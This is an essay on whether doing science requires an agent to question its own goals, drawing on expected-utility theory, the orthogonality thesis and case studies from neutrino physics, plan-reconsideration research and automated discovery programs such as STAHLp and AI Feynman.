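# Does doing science require the ability to question one's own goals?

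## What the claim says and the kinds of goal it could mean

Scientists often change their goals as they work. One view of science holds that an agent (a person, animal or machine that acts to bring something about) must be able to question its own goals to do science at all. This view can be extended to intelligence in general by adding that anything unable to do science cannot be generally intelligent. The extension has interested people who write about artificial intelligence, because a well-known argument about the dangers of advanced AI depends on the idea that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

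Suppose a team of physicists is building a detector to search for a new particle. Before they finish, another group publishes a finding that the particle, if it exists, is far too light for this detector to register. The team abandons the half-built detector and starts building one that can register light particles. The physicists have given up their goal of finishing the first detector, but they want to find the particle as much as before. Whether the example supports the claim that doing science requires the ability to question one's own goals depends on which of these counts as the goal.

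### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something an agent pursues because it serves another goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an online essay from Read the Sequences, gives the example of a person who wants chocolate. She wants her keys so she can get into the car, and she wants to get into the car so she can drive to a supermarket that sells chocolate. When she hears that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, she drops all three instrumental goals and orders a chocolate pizza instead, because she still wants chocolate as much as before.

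The phrase "for its own sake" is less clear than it looks. A man wants to give his sister penicillin because it will cure her pneumonia, so that goal is instrumental. He also wants to save her life, which seems final. But he would not save her life if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Does that make saving her life instrumental as well? The essay's way out is to attach value to whole outcomes by means of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. "She recovers" and "she recovers and the Earth disappears" are then different outcomes with different numbers. Actions have no utility of their own in this scheme. An action has an expected utility, which the agent works out from the outcomes that might follow:

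EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of an outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

In this formula, U represents the agent's final goals. Its instrumental goals depend on P, its beliefs about causes and effects. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to his sister, but U would not change. An agent of this kind can learn a great deal and drop many instrumental goals without changing its final goal.

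People fit this scheme only loosely. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, cite an economic theorem that some utility function represents any rational agent's preferences, and add that most economic theory treats that function as unchangeable. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), remarks that humans may often not know precisely what their final goals are, and the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), leaves open whether humans have final goals at all. A scientist who wants "to understand the Sun" has a goal too vague to quantify, and sooner or later she has to make it more definite. This is goal specification, and although it can look like a change of goal from outside, she has not given up her original goal.

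### Questioning a goal and revising it

To question a goal is to ask whether it is worth pursuing. Goal revision means replacing or changing a goal, at any level. Either can happen without the other. An astronomer can ask every winter whether her survey deserves another year and still continue it until she retires. People's goals also shift under the influence of friends, employers and fashion without anyone questioning them.

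Müller and Cannon (2021) draw finer distinctions in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, listing four ways an intelligent agent might fail to act on better goals. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but not inclined to. It might also reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revised goals. Häggström numbers these and discusses them one at a time, which is sensible because "an agent must revise its goals" is a much stronger claim than "an agent must be able to question its goals".

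The detector story is an example of revising a goal, whereas the view people might draw from it is about the ability to question goals. Someone who argues from one to the other needs to explain how the two are linked. One possible link is that no agent could revise its goals sensibly without questioning them, but the woman with the car keys hardly seems to have questioned anything when she noticed that the keys were no longer any use.

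### Four levels at which a research goal can change

The physicists' goals form a stack, with the detector near the bottom and whatever they care about for its own sake at the top. A change can come at any of four levels:

1. The plan: the team still wants to find the same particle, and builds a different detector to do it.
2. The problem: researchers who set out to learn about the inside of the Sun from the neutrinos it emits (very light particles that pass through almost everything) start asking what happens to neutrinos on their way to Earth.
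3. The standard of success: physicists who used to accept only explanations in which one body pushes another come to accept a mathematical law with no pushing in it.
4. The final goal: a physicist who wanted to understand nature for its own sake stops caring about that, and comes to want something else for its own sake.

Changes of plan are the least controversial case. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that regular stretching helps, and adds stretching to her practice. Her behaviour changes because her knowledge has changed, and her goal of avoiding injury makes that knowledge relevant.

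A change of problem goes deeper, because it involves problem formulation, which means deciding what to explain and what would count as a solution before searching for one. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) considers a machine researcher with a single objective and raises the concern that it would disregard an unrelated question it came across, however important. The paper suggests giving the machine several objectives, or a broader goal that covers both the old question and the new one. Even then, the machine would have to judge which of two questions is more valuable, and the paper treats that ability as an open problem. The example slightly complicates both answers to the report's question, because the machine with a single objective does look like a poor scientist, but the suggested remedy is a higher-level goal that the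 machine need not question.

The level of a change also depends on whose goal it is. When the team abandons its first detector, the physicist who wanted to find the particle loses a plan, while an engineer who had come to love the machine for its own sake loses a final goal. Both may well do the same things next, so an observer cannot tell the level of the change from behaviour alone. Standards of success are especially hard to classify. A physicist may value simple theories because they have tended to turn out true, which makes her standard a means to something else, or she may value simplicity for its own sake, which makes it part of her final goal.

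### Three claims about what is necessary

The view about science and goals is really three claims, each of which makes goal revision necessary for something:

- The science claim: an agent must be able to revise its goals in order to do science.
- The complex-work claim: an agent must be able to revise its goals in order to do other kinds of complex work, such as commanding an army or treating the sick.
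- The general-intelligence claim: an agent must be able to revise its goals in order to be generally intelligent, that is, competent across a wide range of tasks.

Each claim has four versions, one for each level, and each version can be about either revising goals or questioning them. That makes twenty-four claims, and they are unlikely to be all true or all false.

The science claim is hard to deny for plans. A team that went on building the first detector after the discovery, because building it was the goal, would be doing science badly if at all. The claim is much easier to doubt for final goals. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a hypothetical machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in this literature. Such a machine could do scientific research in order to make more paperclips, provided it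 understood which investigations would yield useful knowledge. If such a machine is possible and could do the research well, the science claim is true of plans and false of final goals.

In discussing complex work, Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out a fixed order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and she may decide to withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. The comparison gives good support for the complex-work claim at the level of the problem, but no support at the level of the final goal, because the general wants to win the war throughout. A general who came to doubt whether the war was worth winning might be wiser, but she would not obviously be better at commanding an army.

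Medicine gives a similar result. A physician begins by trying to cure a patient's cancer, learns that it has spread too far, and tries instead to give him some comfortable months at home. She has changed the problem, and also her standard of what a successful treatment would be. The good of the patient can have been her final goal throughout. (One could also say that she has only specified that goal, having never needed to decide before what his good consisted in.)

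The general-intelligence claim depends heavily on what general intelligence includes, which is in dispute. If it means matching human beings at everything they can do with their minds, then a generally intelligent agent must be able to ask whether its deepest aims are worth having, because some human beings ask this. The claim then holds for questioning final goals, even if no scientist has ever needed to question one. The claim does not follow from a looser definition, on which an agent only has to be good at many different tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses another standard, which includes "Intrinsic Goal Formation", an agent's own generation of goals, but an agent could generate goals without ever questioning them.

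These differences matter most when inferring the general-intelligence claim from the science claim. That inference assumes that every generally intelligent agent can do science, which is not trivial, since many intelligent people never could or never would. It also requires both claims to be about the same level of goal. That scientists have to change their plans does not show that a generally intelligent agent must be able to change its final goal, even if both are true.

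### The orthogonality thesis

The general-intelligence claim threatens the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012. The thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human being might want only to count the grains of sand on an island.

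"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a restricted sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to goals that the agent takes as given. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it leaves open how hard it would be to build a machine with some particular goal, or which goals machines are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that people tend to hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated" instead. If that reading were right, AI systems would be extremely unlikely to end up with the goals their makers intend.

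Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any achievable goal, there is some possible intelligent agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or unable to think clearly about itself, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. According to the entry, the strong form would be false if a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake had to be less intelligent than one that makes them only for pay, because it needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are.

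Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction. Their strong thesis is that nearly any pairing of intelligence and final goal can exist in any environment, and their weak thesis is that for nearly any pairing there is some environment where it can exist. Arbital's distinction is more relevant to science because it concerns what an agent must be unable to think about.

Suppose science does require the ability to question final goals. A sand-counting machine that was good at physics would then have to be able to ask whether counting sand is worth doing. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since the machine might ask and answer yes. But suppose also that any sufficiently intelligent agent that asks this about counting sand will answer no and change its goal. Then no machine could be brilliant at physics and go on counting sand for its own sake, and even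 the weak form of the thesis would be false. A designer might try to preserve the goal by making the machine unable to raise the question. But if questioning final goals is part of doing science, this would make the machine worse at science, which the strong form rules out.

None of this follows if science only requires revising plans and problems. Bostrom himself expects intelligent agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn.

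The physicist David Deutsch supports the general-intelligence claim in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He writes that "Objectives are ideas like any others" and that a machine with general intelligence would keep modifying its own. In a later remark, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations". Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt that it holds for general intelligence. Häggström replies that the argument about AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values altogether, whereas *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps it and attributes the questioning of objectives to wisdom rather than intelligence.

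## Why a discovery changes which detector to build

The invented team that abandoned its half-built detector has real counterparts in neutrino physics. Researchers in a South Dakota mine counted neutrinos from the Sun and found far fewer than predicted, and other physicists then built a very different detector to find out why. A team in a Japanese mine built a water tank to look for proton decay, and within months its leader wanted to use the tank to study the Sun. These physicists clearly revised some of their goals, but it is less clear that any of them revised a final goal, and a short calculation shows that they didn't need to.

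### From Homestake to Sudbury

The Sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion in its core. This fusion releases neutrinos, which scientists can count to study the core. Nakahata (2022), in *History of Solar Neutrino Observations*, writes that the chemist Raymond Davis set up the Homestake experiment in the 1960s to identify the main fusion reactions.

Davis's detector was a tank of 615 tons of dry-cleaning fluid, 1,480 metres underground. A neutrino that strikes a chlorine atom in the fluid can turn it into a radioactive atom of argon. Every two to four months his team flushed out the argon and counted the few atoms as they decayed. According to *Neutrino Astrophysics* (2012), Davis designed the tank to catch about one neutrino a day, out of the roughly 10^18 energetic ones that passed through it.

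Physicists give the rate in solar neutrino units, where one unit is 10^-36 captures per second per target atom. Nakahata cites a version of the standard model of the Sun that predicted 8.5 ± 1.8 units, and *Solar Neutrino Spectroscopy* (2017) gives one that predicted 7.7. Over 108 runs between 1970 and 1994, Davis's team measured an average of 2.56 units, about a third of the predicted rate.

Physicists first suspected the detector, then the prediction. The number of energetic neutrinos depends on roughly the 22nd power of the temperature at the Sun's core, so a small error in the temperature could account for the whole deficit. If the core were 5% cooler than the model assumed, the number would fall to 0.95^22, or 0.32, of the predicted value. The other possibility was that the neutrinos changed on the way. Neutrinos come in three types (electron, muon and tau), but the Sun makes only the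 electron type, and Davis's chlorine registered only that type. If two thirds of the neutrinos had turned into other types before they reached South Dakota, he would have missed them.

A bigger tank of dry-cleaning fluid would have helped little, because it would have measured the same third more precisely, and both explanations predicted a third. Physicists needed a detector that could count all the types of neutrino, and the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Ontario could. The SNO collaboration writes in *Neutrino Observations from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* that it built the detector to resolve the puzzle.

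McDonald, in *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory Results*, describes how SNO used 1,000 tonnes of heavy water two kilometres underground. In heavy water, the nucleus of each hydrogen atom contains a neutron as well as a proton. Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*, explain how this distinguishes electron neutrinos from the other types. At solar energies, only an electron neutrino can turn the neutron into a proton and release an electron, which gives off light in the water. But a neutrino of any type can split the nucleus, and SNO detects the freed neutron by the burst of gamma rays emitted when another nucleus captures it. Comparing the two reactions gives the share of neutrinos that have changed type, whatever the temperature of the Sun's core. A third reaction, in which a neutrino knocks an electron forward, can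 involve any type but is much more likely with electron neutrinos, and serves as a check.

From 306 days of data, the SNO team estimated that 5.09 million neutrinos of all types arrive per square centimetre per second in the high-energy part of the spectrum that SNO could detect. The solar model predicted 5.05 million. Only 1.76 million were still electron neutrinos, which is 35% of the prediction and close to what Davis had found. The team estimated the other types at 3.41 million, a result very unlikely to be a fluctuation. (The two parts add up to slightly more than 5.09 million because the team used all three reactions to estimate them.) So Davis had counted correctly, and the solar model was about right.

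The move from Homestake to SNO changed both the plan and the problem. Heavy water replaced the chlorine tank, and the question shifted from what goes on inside the Sun to what happens to neutrinos on their way to Earth. But SNO's total neutrino count also served Davis's original purpose, because it confirmed the model of the fusion reactions that he had set out to test. It is also hard to find one agent who revised a goal, since Davis's experiment kept taking data until 1994 and a different collaboration built SNO.

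### Kamiokande's refit

The Kamiokande team changed its mind about its tank of water. Theories from the 1970s that unify three of the forces of nature predicted that protons eventually decay, with a typical lifetime of about 10^30 years, though that figure could have been wrong by a factor of a hundred. No one can watch a proton for that long, but a thousand tonnes of water contain about 6 × 10^32 protons and neutrons. Even if the lifetime were 10^32 years, about six of them should decay every year, each giving off a flash of light. In *The start of things for Kamiokande*, Suzuki (2022) describes how the physicist Masatoshi Koshiba proposed a detector to look for these flashes.

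Koshiba changed his detector's design before digging began. His first design needed thousands of light sensors and cost too much, so he settled for 3,000 tonnes of water and 1,000 sensors, each five inches across. The ministry of education approved it. Then he heard that an American group had proposed 8,000 tonnes and 2,000 sensors of the same size, which would be much better at finding proton decays. The ministry would not pay for more sensors, so Koshiba persuaded a manufacturer, Hamamatsu, to develop sensors 20 inches across, with sixteen times the area. The American proposal gave him reason to redesign because it changed what his approved design was likely to achieve, even though it contained no new findings about protons.

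The detector started taking data in July 1983. Nakahata notes that if the original theory was right, the detector should have recorded tens of proton decays within a few months. The first analysis found two possible decays among 57 events, and the team never confirmed one. Meanwhile, the physicists had noticed that the detector was also recording electrons from the decay of muons, particles that cosmic rays produce. These signals showed that it could register energies down to about 10 million electronvolts, though the trigger was set at about three times that. At the lower energy, it would be able to detect the most energetic neutrinos from the Sun, and in the autumn of 1983 Koshiba proposed refitting it to do so.

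The refit took more than three years. The team surrounded the tank with an outer layer of water and 123 more sensors to screen out radiation from the rock, and a group from the University of Pennsylvania built new electronics. Radon in the mine water was the worst problem. At first it set off the detector several hundred times a second, while the physicists hoped to detect perhaps one solar neutrino a day. They recirculated the water instead of adding fresh water, so that the radon decayed, and then sealed the system against the mine's air.

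The detector was almost ready by early 1987, and that February the light and neutrinos of an exploding star reached Earth. The refitted detector recorded a burst of 12 neutrino events, according to *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020), and detectors in the United States and the Soviet Union recorded another 13 between them. Kamiokande later measured 48% of the predicted number of energetic solar neutrinos, which confirmed Davis's deficit by a different method. The "nde" in its name, which had stood for "Nucleon Decay Experiment", came to stand for "Neutrino Detection Experiment".

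The change of name makes the change of goal look bigger than it was. *Searches for Baryon Number Violation in Neutrino Experiments* (2022) points out that Kamiokande's original proposal had already mentioned supernova neutrinos, and proton decay was still near the top of the agenda for Super-Kamiokande, the much larger successor approved in 1991. In 1983 the team reordered its priorities and changed a good deal of the hardware. Detecting the supernova was partly luck. A possibility can stand in a proposal for years without much influence on anyone's plans, and *Absolute Values of Neutrino Masses* mentions that the team had set the experiment's clock by hand because nobody thought exact times would matter.

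### Changing detectors with a fixed utility function

We can write out the choice between detectors with the expected-utility formula. Suppose a team can afford only one of two detectors. Detector A has a 0.5 chance of making a finding worth 100 to the team, and detector B has a 0.1 chance of making a finding worth 200. A detector that finds nothing is worth 0. Then someone discovers, say, that the particle is very light, which lowers A's chance to 0.05 and raises B's to 0.4.

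| Detector | Worth of its finding | Chance before | Expected utility before | Chance after | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 5 |
| B | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 80 |

Before the discovery, the team should build A, whose expected worth is 50 to B's 20, and afterwards it should build B, whose expected worth is 80 to A's 5. The utility function, which is the column of worths, stays the same. The discovery changes only the chances, and this changes the team's instrumental goal from building A to building B.

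Kamiokande in 1983 fits this pattern well. A few months of data had made a quick sighting of proton decay less likely and a measurement of solar neutrinos more likely. Suppose that finishing A would cost another 10, in the same units, and starting B from scratch would cost 40. After the discovery, finishing A is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and starting B is worth 80 − 40 = 40. Money already spent on A should not count in either sum, but what the team built with it can make B cheaper. This helped Koshiba greatly, because his solar neutrino detector was mostly his proton decay detector with new electronics.

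An agent that cannot drop a subgoal does badly here. A machine with the same utility function as the team, but designed to be unable to abandon a detector once it has started building one, would still finish A after the discovery. It would get an expected utility of 5 instead of 80, which is worse by its own standard. In this sense, the claim that doing science requires the ability to question one's own goals is true at the level of plans.

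Suppose a second machine has the final goal of building A-type detectors. It also finishes A after the discovery, but it loses nothing by doing so, because finding the particle was never part of its utility function. If an outsider used the machines' materials to build B instead, the first machine, which cannot drop its subgoal, would gain 75, while the second would lose. The second machine does not really count as a bad particle hunter, because it is not trying to find particles. To show that science requires an agent to question its final goals, someone would need a case in which a machine does want to find the particle, can drop any subgoal, and still fails as a scientist.

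A defender of that view could object that the team in the table merely reacts to news, whereas good scientists go looking for reasons to doubt what they are doing. But an agent with a fixed utility function has a reason to do this as well. Suppose that nobody has made the discovery yet, and that a cheap preliminary experiment would show whether the particle is light. The team gives this a chance of 0.2. If the particle is light, the chances for A and B become 0.05 and 0.4, as before. If it is not, they have to be 0.6125 and 0.025, so that the two cases average out to the original 0.5 and 0.1. The team would then build A and expect 0.6125 × 100 = 61.25. Its expected utility if it does the preliminary experiment first is

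0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 61.25 = 65,

compared with 50 if it builds A straight away. It should be willing to pay up to 15 for an experiment whose only use is to tell it whether its current plan is a mistake. That is questioning an instrumental goal in the full sense, and the motive for it comes from a goal that the team does not question.

### How often to reopen a plan

Laboratories get news all the time, and most of it makes no difference to what they should build. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that an agent with limited time cannot reconsider all its options whenever something happens. While the agent deliberates, the world may change in ways that make its assumptions false.

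On their account, plans save effort in two ways. A plan gives the agent a definite problem to solve. For example, someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to work out whether to borrow it or buy it. A plan also lets the agent ignore options that are incompatible with it. The agent would lose both benefits if she reconsidered the plan every few minutes, so plans should be fairly stable. But she makes them without knowing everything that will happen, so they should also be open to revision.

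Bratman and colleagues build this compromise into the design of an artificial agent. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans, but an override lets some of them through. The agent then compares the new option with the old plan and may well keep the plan. Their example is a robot called Rosie, who goes to repair a computer display, carrying a new picture tube. She arrives and finds that someone has turned the contrast off. Turning it up is much easier than fitting the tube, so it is worth reconsidering her plan. In another version, she finds that the old tube can be repaired. After a complicated comparison, she chooses the repair, which is only slightly better than replacing the tube. She would have done more good by skipping the comparison, fitting the new tube and moving on to her next job.

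No setting of the override avoids every mistake. If the designer makes Rosie less inclined to waste time on small improvements, she will sometimes miss a large one. Bratman and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent disposed to deliberate only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would hardly need to deliberate, because it could adopt the new option each time.

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani separates the question of when an agent should reconsider a plan from the question of how it should revise its plans if it changes its mind. Reconsidering a plan is the same as questioning an instrumental goal, and revising it is goal revision at the lowest level. The ability to question one's goals is therefore not mysterious at the level of plans. Engineers have been trying to build it into machines since the 1980s, but they find it difficult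 to make a machine use it at the right times.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this by experiment in a version of Tileworld, the simulated environment from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld*. A single agent moves around a grid where holes appear at unpredictable times and places, each worth some number of points. In the original version, the agent scores by pushing tiles into a hole, and in simplified versions it only has to reach the hole. While the agent is heading for one hole, a better one may appear.

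Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that differed in how often they reconsidered their plans. A "cautious" agent deliberated at every clock tick. A "bold" agent, which Cariani prefers to call "stubborn", deliberated only after carrying out its current plan. A third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani reports that the bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and that the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

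The bold agent's advantage depends on how long planning takes. If deliberation took no time, the cautious agent would lose nothing by deliberating. The longer each round of deliberation takes, the faster the world has to change before constant reconsideration is worthwhile.

Suppose that reviewing the choice between the two detectors uses up 3 units of value in meetings and lost working time, and that a discovery that reverses their ranking would make switching worth 75 units. Ignoring any loss from switching late, a review is worthwhile when the chance of such a discovery since the last review is above 3/75, or 4%. If the chance is 1% a month, a monthly review isn't worthwhile, because its expected gain is only 0.75 units. After four months the expected gain is still just under 3 units, and after five it is about 3.7. If the chance is 10% a month, the team should hold a review every month.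 But if a review uses up 10 units instead of 3, even this team should wait two months.

Reviewing the plan for a large physics detector is usually slow and expensive, since it may involve several institutions and a ministry, and discoveries that make a whole design pointless are rare. We would therefore expect good teams to be fairly stubborn, and they often are. An experimenter who reconsidered every week whether neutrinos were worth counting would not have collected 108 runs of data. So even if science depends on the ability to question one's goals, more questioning does not always make for better science, because questioning plans too much is as much a fault as questioning them too little.

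Koshiba proposed his refit in response to the data, within months of switching the detector on and long before any sensible schedule would have called for a review. This fits one of Cariani's criticisms of Kinny and Georgeff, that their agents reconsider at fixed intervals when they ought to respond to changes in their situation. Pollack and Ringuette's agent did a little better, because it reopened its plan when a new hole was worth more points, by some margin, than its current target. But points are not always the right measure, since an agent racing to reach a certain total might do best to fill a small hole close by.

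Cariani also considers a more general rule, under which an agent compares the overall desirability of its options. But this takes about as much effort as full deliberation, which the filter was meant to avoid. He proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible option looks good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. Physicists often have checks like this. A team that learns a particle's mass can see at once whether it falls outside their detector's range, and so whether to reconsider their plan.

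Planning research has also tried to give machines a larger role in choosing goals. A traditional planning program receives a goal and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. In work on "goal reasoning", the program can also set, rank and drop its own goals as it runs. Typically it predicts what should happen next, detects when something else happens, searches for an explanation, and adopts a new goal if the explanation gives a reason to. Choosing goals can't be entirely separated from planning. A traveller who wants to see five cities in a week may not know which one to leave out until she has tried to draw up an itinerary.

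The design by Bratman and colleagues contains the beginnings of this. One component proposes options in response to changes in the environment, including options that serve no existing plan. If the agent has to give up a plan, the desire behind it can prompt a new plan when an opportunity arises. A goal-reasoning program may adopt goals that nobody gave it, but it needs some basis for preferring one new goal to another. Its designers usually supply that basis as standing desires, priorities or rules.

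### Where the worths come from

In the example with two detectors, the team already knows that A's finding is worth 100 and B's is worth 200. That is a lot to know, since it means, among other things, that the team would be indifferent between getting A's finding for certain and having an even chance of getting B's.

Expected-utility theory gives limited help with these numbers. Its usual justifications start from an agent's preferences among actions and calculate the probabilities and utilities that would fit them. On that reading, the 100 and the 200 are a record of what the team already prefers, so the team cannot use them to decide what to prefer. Cariani quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who points out that people often imagine the reverse, with an agent using probabilities and utilities to calculate what to do.

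The calculation is also hard to use to explain what scientists have done, because different changes can produce the same totals. After the discovery, A had an expected utility of 5 and B had 80. The totals would be the same if the chances had stayed at 0.5 and 0.1 and the worths had changed to 10 and 800. An observer who saw only that the team switched to B could not tell which had changed. We know that the chances changed in the invented case because we stipulated that the discovery concerned the particle's mass. In the real case, Davis's deficit made a detector for all types of neutrino much more attractive, perhaps because it raised the chance of finding neutrinos that had changed type, or perhaps because an accurate count of them now seemed to matter more. Physicists did not write down such numbers at the time, and both explanations fit what they did.

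A defender of the fixed-goal explanation can answer that findings are a means to a further goal. If physicists want above all to understand nature, the value of a finding depends on how much it would add to their understanding, and that value can change while the final goal stays the same. This seems right, but physicists have to make such a vague goal more specific before they can use it to choose between detectors. In 1983 Koshiba's team had to weigh one way of learning about matter against another. They could use data from the tank to estimate how likely they were to see a proton decay or a solar neutrino, but not how much either would be worth.

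## How scientists reformulate the problem they are solving

Koshiba's team knew which questions it was choosing between and what a result would look like for each, but scientists often have to start without that knowledge. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, argue that coming up with the problem is the hardest part of science and that solving it is easy by comparison.

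### The easy problem and the hard problem

The easy problem, in their sense, is an optimisation problem that someone has already specified. It has an input, such as a protein's amino acid sequence, an output, such as the protein's three-dimensional shape, and an objective function, which is a rule that scores each output, for example by its distance from the true shape. A scientist can then collect examples and run a program that searches for the best score. The engineering may take years, but the scientist knows from the start what would count as success.

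The hard problem is to decide on the input, the output and the objective function. Battleday and Gershman describe how human scientists do this as a loop:

1. Specify the domain, meaning the phenomena that a theory has to explain.
2. Specify the constraints, meaning the conditions that existing knowledge places on any acceptable theory.
3. Search for a theory that meets the constraints and explains the phenomena. This step is the easy problem.
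4. Find that the problem was the wrong one. The theory may contradict itself, or it may turn out to explain more than anyone intended. There may be no single theory that covers the whole domain, or someone may report a new phenomenon.
5. Specify the domain or the constraints again, and go back to the search. A change in one often forces a change in the other, because merging two domains, say, brings new constraints with it.

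In terms of the four levels, a new domain changes the problem, while a new constraint can also change the standard of success. Battleday and Gershman think such changes happen in everyday research as well as in scientific revolutions, since first-year graduate students aren't given a catalogue of optimisation problems to choose from. They argue that most programs for scientific discovery carry out only the third step, because the programmers have already done the first two.

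### Lavoisier and STAHLp

In the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning and rusting by phlogiston, a flammable substance that supposedly escaped from the material. On this theory, a metal that turns to powder when slowly heated has lost phlogiston. Chemists called the powder a calx, now known as an oxide. But lead gets heavier when it turns into calx, which is hard to explain if it has lost something. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected an unusual gas. Antoine Lavoisier eventually named it oxygen and proposed that it enters a metal as the calx forms.

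Rose and Langley (1986), in *Chemical Discovery as Belief Revision*, describe a program called STAHLp that reasons about chemicals in roughly the way eighteenth-century chemists did. Its inputs are reactions and statements about what substances consist of. It has three main rules: replace a compound with its components, cancel anything that occurs on both sides, and, when one substance stands alone on a side, infer that it consists of whatever is on the other side. For example, suppose that calx of iron and charcoal react to form iron and ash, and that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. The program reasons:

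calx of iron + charcoal → iron + ash

calx of iron + phlogiston + ash → iron + ash

calx of iron + phlogiston → iron

It concludes that iron is a compound of calx and phlogiston, as the phlogiston chemists believed.

The program detects an error when one side of a formula ends up empty and the other doesn't. This is how it arrives at oxygen. It starts with two beliefs, one from the phlogiston theorist Georg Ernst Stahl and one from Priestley's observation:

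mercury = calx of mercury + phlogiston

calx of mercury = mercury + oxygen

Substituting the first into the second gives

calx of mercury = calx of mercury + phlogiston + oxygen

nothing = phlogiston + oxygen

The program then traces the leftovers to the beliefs they came from, lists possible repairs, and selects the one that affects the fewest other beliefs. It adds oxygen to the mercury side of Stahl's belief. Phlogiston must also be removed from the other side for the formula to balance. The result is Lavoisier's account, in which mercury and oxygen combine to form calx of mercury.

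Battleday and Gershman point out that the programmers supplied much of this. The programmers picked two beliefs from a large and inconsistent collection. Chemists also knew that mercury gives off coloured fumes on contact with nitrous acid, and their evidence on whether metals other than lead gain weight was inconclusive or even negative. The programmers also allowed a gas to be an ingredient. Most chemists in continental Europe would have rejected this, because they thought that substances arose from earth, water and sometimes fire, and that air had no chemical properties.

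The programmers also supplied the test of success. STAHLp ignores amounts, so any quantity of a substance on one side of a reaction cancels any quantity on the other. Rose and Langley defend this by saying that the early chemists cared more about whether a substance was present than about how much there was. This fairly describes the phlogiston chemists, but Lavoisier's great change was to start keeping track of amounts.

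Lavoisier began by adding air to the domain. Earlier chemists had weighed solids and liquids before and after a reaction but had not routinely measured the air around them, so the two totals seldom matched. This didn't worry them much, because many believed that matter could dissipate into nothing. Lavoisier measured the volume of air a reaction absorbed or released, and used the air's density to convert that volume into a weight. He then extended the domain to every process that absorbs or releases air. When some of the results disagreed, he concluded that there must be several kinds of air with different densities, and developed equipment to measure them. He found that calx of mercury gives off one gas when heated with charcoal and another, oxygen, when heated alone.

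Lavoisier therefore changed the domain, which now included air, and the list of possible ingredients, which now included gases. He also changed the objective function. A good account of a reaction was now one that made

| total weight before − total weight after |

as close to zero as possible, with air included in both totals. He did not change the question of what happens to a metal when it turns into calx.

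The change was less neat than this summary suggests. The SHiPS Resource Center, an educational site on the history of science, reports that historians now see the Chemical Revolution as more gradual. Chemists at the time recognised problems in Lavoisier's theories of acids and heat, and many went on defending phlogiston after the discovery of oxygen. So the news of Priestley's gas did not force everyone to accept Lavoisier's version of the problem. Rose and Langley (1986) similarly note in *STAHLp*, a shorter paper on the program, that different repairs correspond to competing theories. The rule for choosing between repairs, which also came from the programmers, therefore determines how the program's theory develops.

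### Maxwell and AI Feynman

Nobody had written a program that reproduces James Clerk Maxwell's discovery of the electromagnetic field, so Battleday and Gershman compare him with AI Feynman, a program that finds physical laws in tables of data. One column of each table holds the quantity to predict, and the others hold the quantities it may depend on, with their units. The program tries a fixed series of techniques until its formula fits the data closely enough. A final test checks whether the formula is algebraically the same as the true law.

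In one table, the quantity to predict is the force between two bodies. The nine other columns hold the two masses, the six coordinates that give the bodies' positions, and the gravitational constant G. The program combines the columns into quantities without units, uses a neural network to find that only differences in position matter, splits the formula into factors and fits polynomials to them. It recovers Newton's law,

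F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where r is the distance between the bodies.

Much of Newton's work had already gone into the table. Newton had to suppose that there was a gravitational constant, that nothing except mass and position mattered, and that a force could act at a distance without a medium. The final test also requires already having the law, so a scientist looking for a new one can't use it.

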